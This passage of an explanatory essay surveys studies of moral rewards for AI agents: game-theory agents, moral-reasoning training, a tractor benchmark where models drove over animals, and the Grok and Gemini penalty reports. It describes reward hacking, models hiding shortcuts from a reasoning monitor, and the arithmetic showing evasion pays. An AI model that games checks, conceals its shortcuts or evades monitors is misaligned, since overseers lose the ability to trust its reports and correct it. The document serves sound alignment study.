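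This wider restraint seems to have depended on the training conditions. When Tennant and colleagues later tested the agents against a partner that moved at random, the deontological agents still avoided defecting after the partner cooperated, but they mostly defected after it defected. A designer who wants an agent to show restraint toward attackers should probably write that into the rule rather than rely on a rule about peaceful partners.

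### What the rule does to the points

The next table gives the average points per round that each policy earns over a long game, calculated from the payoff table. For the second policy against tit-for-tat, the figure also averages over the possible starting moves.

| Policy | Against tit-for-tat | Against a random partner | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
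| Spare cooperators, retaliate against defectors | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

Against tit-for-tat, following the moral rule raises the agent's score. An agent that always cooperates earns three times as much as one that always defects, because its partner reciprocates. Against a random partner, an agent loses half a point per round if it never defects against cooperators, and a whole point if it always cooperates. Against a constant defector, an agent loses nothing under a rule that permits retaliation, but gives up the only available point under a rule that also forbids defecting against defectors.

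The agent with the game reward learned to defect against tit-for-tat, which is odd because cooperating would have earned it more. The training probably scored each round separately, so the agent never connected a defection with the partner's response in the next round. Tennant and colleagues raise a similar possibility about the utilitarian agent, which may have been unable to account for the order of moves. If so, the moral reward made up for the agent's failure to plan ahead, and a selfish agent that did plan ahead would have needed less correction.

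Changing the reward halfway through training also worked, at least partly. Agents that spent 500 episodes on the game reward and then 500 on a moral one became more cooperative, though during training they cooperated less than agents with a moral reward throughout. The two groups behaved similarly in the later tests. When two language models trained against each other, the game and deontological rewards gave much the same results as before, and the other two rewards led to slightly more defection.

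### Carrying the rule into other games

A penalty written for one game's payoffs is of little use if the agent follows the rule only in that game. Tennant and colleagues tested the trained agents on four other two-player games with different payoffs, and renamed the moves "action3" and "action4". They measured moral regret, the gap between the best moral reward available and the one the agent received. The deontological agents' moral regret was very low in all of the games.

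The utilitarian agents had more trouble, cooperating almost regardless of the game, even in one where players have to defect to reach the highest joint total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always maximises the joint total, so training gave the agents no way to distinguish the utilitarian rule from a rule of always cooperating. An agent can therefore learn a simpler habit even when its reward function defines the moral principle exactly.

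Some of what the agents learned was also tied to particular words. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the agents' behaviour changed, and the researchers concluded that the model couldn't reason about the two labels in reverse. The agents also tended to choose between these labels in the familiar pattern when an unrelated prompt mentioned a game but had no payoff table. The transfer test used new labels, but it doesn't fully rule out reliance on labels, because the cooperative move still had the lower number. An agent that always picked the lower-numbered option would look like the utilitarian agent, but not like the deontological one, which changed its move according to what its partner had done.

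### Rewarding moral reasoning

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, argue that these games are too similar to prove that an agent has learned a general principle. They also object that rewarding only the action leaves the reasoning behind it unexamined. Their training uses 680 everyday dilemmas, each with two options, on which human annotators had disagreed. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, worked through every dilemma three times, as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist (who asks what a good person would do). The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, then earned reward both for choosing the option that fitted its assigned theory and for reasoning in that theory's terms.

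On dilemmas that the agent had not seen in training, its alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. These gains look enormous on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scale stretches differences. If $s_f$ is roughly the share of dilemmas in which the agent's choice fits theory $f$, the score is

$$\tilde s_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_{g} e^{s_g/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the three theories and $\tau$ is a number the researchers choose. With $\tau = 0.1$, an agent whose choices fit utilitarianism 70% of the time and the other two theories 60% of the time would score 0.58 for utilitarianism and 0.21 for each of the others. The results are good evidence that training moved the agent in the intended direction, and much weaker evidence about how far.

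The designer also let Claude decide what a utilitarian should do in each dilemma, so the agent learned Claude's version of utilitarianism. The dilemmas contain no separate task, so there is no task performance for the moral reward to reduce.

Arth Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (a different Singh from the Craftax researcher), compared rewards for actions with rewards for reasoning. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat and learned from one of two formulas:

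$$R = R_{\text{game}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{action}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = R_{\text{game}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The action term follows the rule about betraying cooperators. For the reasoning term, a language model grades the agent's reasoning from 0 to 4 on matters such as whether it fits the moral rule and supports the chosen move. Singh then gave the agents 200 yes-or-no questions from ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. The table shows the percentage correct.

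| Training | Gemma, 27 billion parameters | Gemma, 9 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 81.0 | 62.5 |
| Game points only | 77.5 | 81.0 | 63.5 |
| Plus reward for actions | 66.5 | 83.0 | 63.0 |
| Plus reward for reasoning | 66.5 | 83.5 | 62.5 |

The largest model lost about 11 points of accuracy under either moral reward and almost nothing under the game reward, so the moral term seems responsible. The loss came from changed answers, not garbled ones. Strangely, moral training made the model worse at a moral test. Nothing in the rule requires this loss, so unlike the loss in the guard example, it doesn't come from complying with the rule. It looks more like a side effect of pushing a general-purpose model hard towards one narrow norm. The two smaller models lost no accuracy, so it is hard to say how often this would happen.

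At the largest size, both moral rewards also made the agents' ethical behaviour more robust to adversarial pressure, with no clear difference between the two.

With smaller models, the reward for reasoning worked less well. The judge gave the 2-billion-parameter model almost the same grade every time, so the grades barely distinguished better moves from worse ones. According to Singh, that model learned to talk morally rather than act morally. Larger models received more varied grades, but Singh warns that they could still learn to produce whatever the judge grades highly, such as long answers or the names of ethical theories. An agent that did this would raise its grades without behaving better. Nobody had checked the judge's grades against people's.

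### Sparing animals with no penalty

A language model can also receive a moral rule as an instruction, with no change to its reward. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in a simulated corn harvest where following the rule used extra fuel. Nine models each drove a pair of tractors. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel, swerve using a little extra (usually 2 units, from a tank of about 200), or leave the pasture, which used more than swerving.

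Both versions of the instructions told the models to bring in the corn and work well together. The moral version added that their team's score would also depend on whether they behaved as a moral agent should. It did not define what that meant or mention animals. The kill rate is the share of encounters in which the model drove over the animal.

| Model | Kill rate, neutral instructions | Kill rate, moral instructions | Moral instructions, reasoning off | Corn harvested under moral instructions, out of 6 |
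|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0% | 0.4% | – | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.6% | 0.9% | – | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100.0% | 2.4% | – | 4.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.4% | 4.5% | 94.3% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.0% | 5.4% | 60.9% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 38.7% | – | 4.3 |
| Mistral Small | 92.2% | 88.8% | no reasoning mode | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | no reasoning mode | 5.3 |

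The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, had a kill rate of 17.8% under the moral instructions, but reasoning was effectively switched off in its neutral run, so the two runs can't be compared fairly.

Under neutral instructions, the models behaved much like the guard robot with a moral weight of zero. They drove carefully enough to avoid almost every rock, and hitting one used up 10 units of fuel, but they gave the animals almost no weight. The moral instructions changed this only in models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Switching the reasoning off brought back most of the killing under the moral instructions, but made little difference under neutral ones because the kill rates were already above 90%.

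Sparing the animals probably reduced the models' harvest very little. Every tractor started with enough fuel to finish the job without killing anything, and no tractor ran out. GPT-5.6 Terra harvested the most corn and killed only three animals in 712 encounters. Some models drove over animals even in the roughly one-fifth of cases where swerving had no downside. Evidently, an agent may break a rule that barely hinders its task if nothing in its goal favours the rule.

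Brazilek and colleagues also varied how much fuel swerving used, from 1 to 8 units. An ideal agent with a fixed moral weight would spare every animal up to some amount of fuel and none above it. The models' behavior changed more gradually. Sonnet 5's kill rate rose from 17% to 38.7%, Terra still spared about 95% of animals when swerving used 8 units, and GPT-5 mini showed no clear response.

Four bullet points in the standard instructions about how the tractor works were also enough to weaken the vague instruction to be moral. Without them, Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from 18% to about 3% and Gemini's from 39% to about 4%. Filler text of the same length had no such effect, so the content of the bullet points mattered. With them, Gemini reasoned more like a driver following the machine's rules and less like a moral agent.

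Naming the moral feature worked much better. When the instructions said that the treatment of animals would count towards the score, the kill rate fell to 0.6% for Sonnet 5 and 0.4% for Haiku. This is close to writing the feature into a reward function, except that the models only read about the score and were not trained on it. The same gap between named and unnamed concerns appeared in the neighbour's field, where all the models took corn and the moral instructions made no significant difference to how much they took. At the barn, nothing in the prompt presented taking the corn as a moral choice or attached a penalty to it, whereas each animal stopped the tractor and the model had to decide what to do.

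### Penalising what the detector sees

At least one commercial developer puts the penalty into training. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a language model that judges how severe an undesirable behaviour is, and a training system that then lowers the reward for that attempt. Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of cases on a test of honesty under pressure, compared with 43% for Grok 4. xAI suggests that better instruction-following may explain the improvement. The card does not give the size of the penalty or compare Grok 4.20 with a model trained without it, so the penalty's contribution is unclear.

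Any such penalty applies to what the judge detects. Models often write out their plans before they answer, so a judge that reads the reasoning can catch a shortcut because the model mentions it. A shortcut here is a form of reward hacking in which the model passes the automatic check on a task without doing the task properly. A training run at Google that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning shows what can go wrong, and Google's researchers later examined what had happened to the model's shortcuts.

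According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The last two percentages are shares of all shortcuts, so the number of silent ones grew faster than their share. If the total rose in proportion to the signs of shortcuts in the solutions, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The silent ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the ones the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. On this rough estimate, the 61% drop came mostly from a change in the model's wording, and the training would have looked very successful to anyone who judged it by how often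 the model discussed shortcuts.

In a comparable run where the judge could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the extra shortcuts, because the model might have taken more anyway as it got better at finding them. The run was small and was not used to train any released model.

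The guard robot's arithmetic explains why silence is attractive. When its sensors missed half of the injuries, the critical weight doubled, but the robot had no influence over what they missed. A language model writes the very text that the detector reads. Let $q$ be the chance that the detector catches a violation. The expected reward of a harmful option is then

$$T - w\,q\,h$$

so the agent can raise its reward by lowering $h$, the chance of harm, or by lowering $q$. Lowering $h$ usually means giving up task reward. Lowering $q$ may take no more than leaving out a sentence.

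Increasing the penalty weight helps only partly. At a weight of 8, the robot would restrain people if it could keep the detection rate below about 94%, and at a weight of 80 it would have to keep the rate below about 9%. At either weight, avoiding detection entirely would gain it 2.5 points, which is all the points it gives up by complying.

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a blog post on the model's safety documents, thezvi reports that Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a reward, so that the model's written reasoning stays useful for catching misbehaviour. Google gives up a source of reward, but its training is less likely to teach the model to evade the monitors. thezvi thinks developers have not yet applied enough of this training pressure to seriously damage monitoring, but adds that monitoring is getting harder for other reasons. Rewards for moral reasoning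 raise the same concern, since they also teach a model what its reasoning should look like.

Shortcuts are becoming rarer in some current models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the safety company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra took shortcuts 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time. Several other developers' models had rates above 10%. These figures don't show whether penalties, better-designed tasks or something else explain the difference.

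Another approach is to teach the model to admit taking a shortcut before reinforcement learning rewards it for taking one. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt had influenced its answer. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers whenever a hint pointed to them. Afterwards, the model acknowledged the hints' influence 94% of the time, and 6% of its responses followed a hint for reward without admitting it, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first stage. The method does not stop the model from following hints, so a designer would learn about the faulty reward but would still have to repair it.
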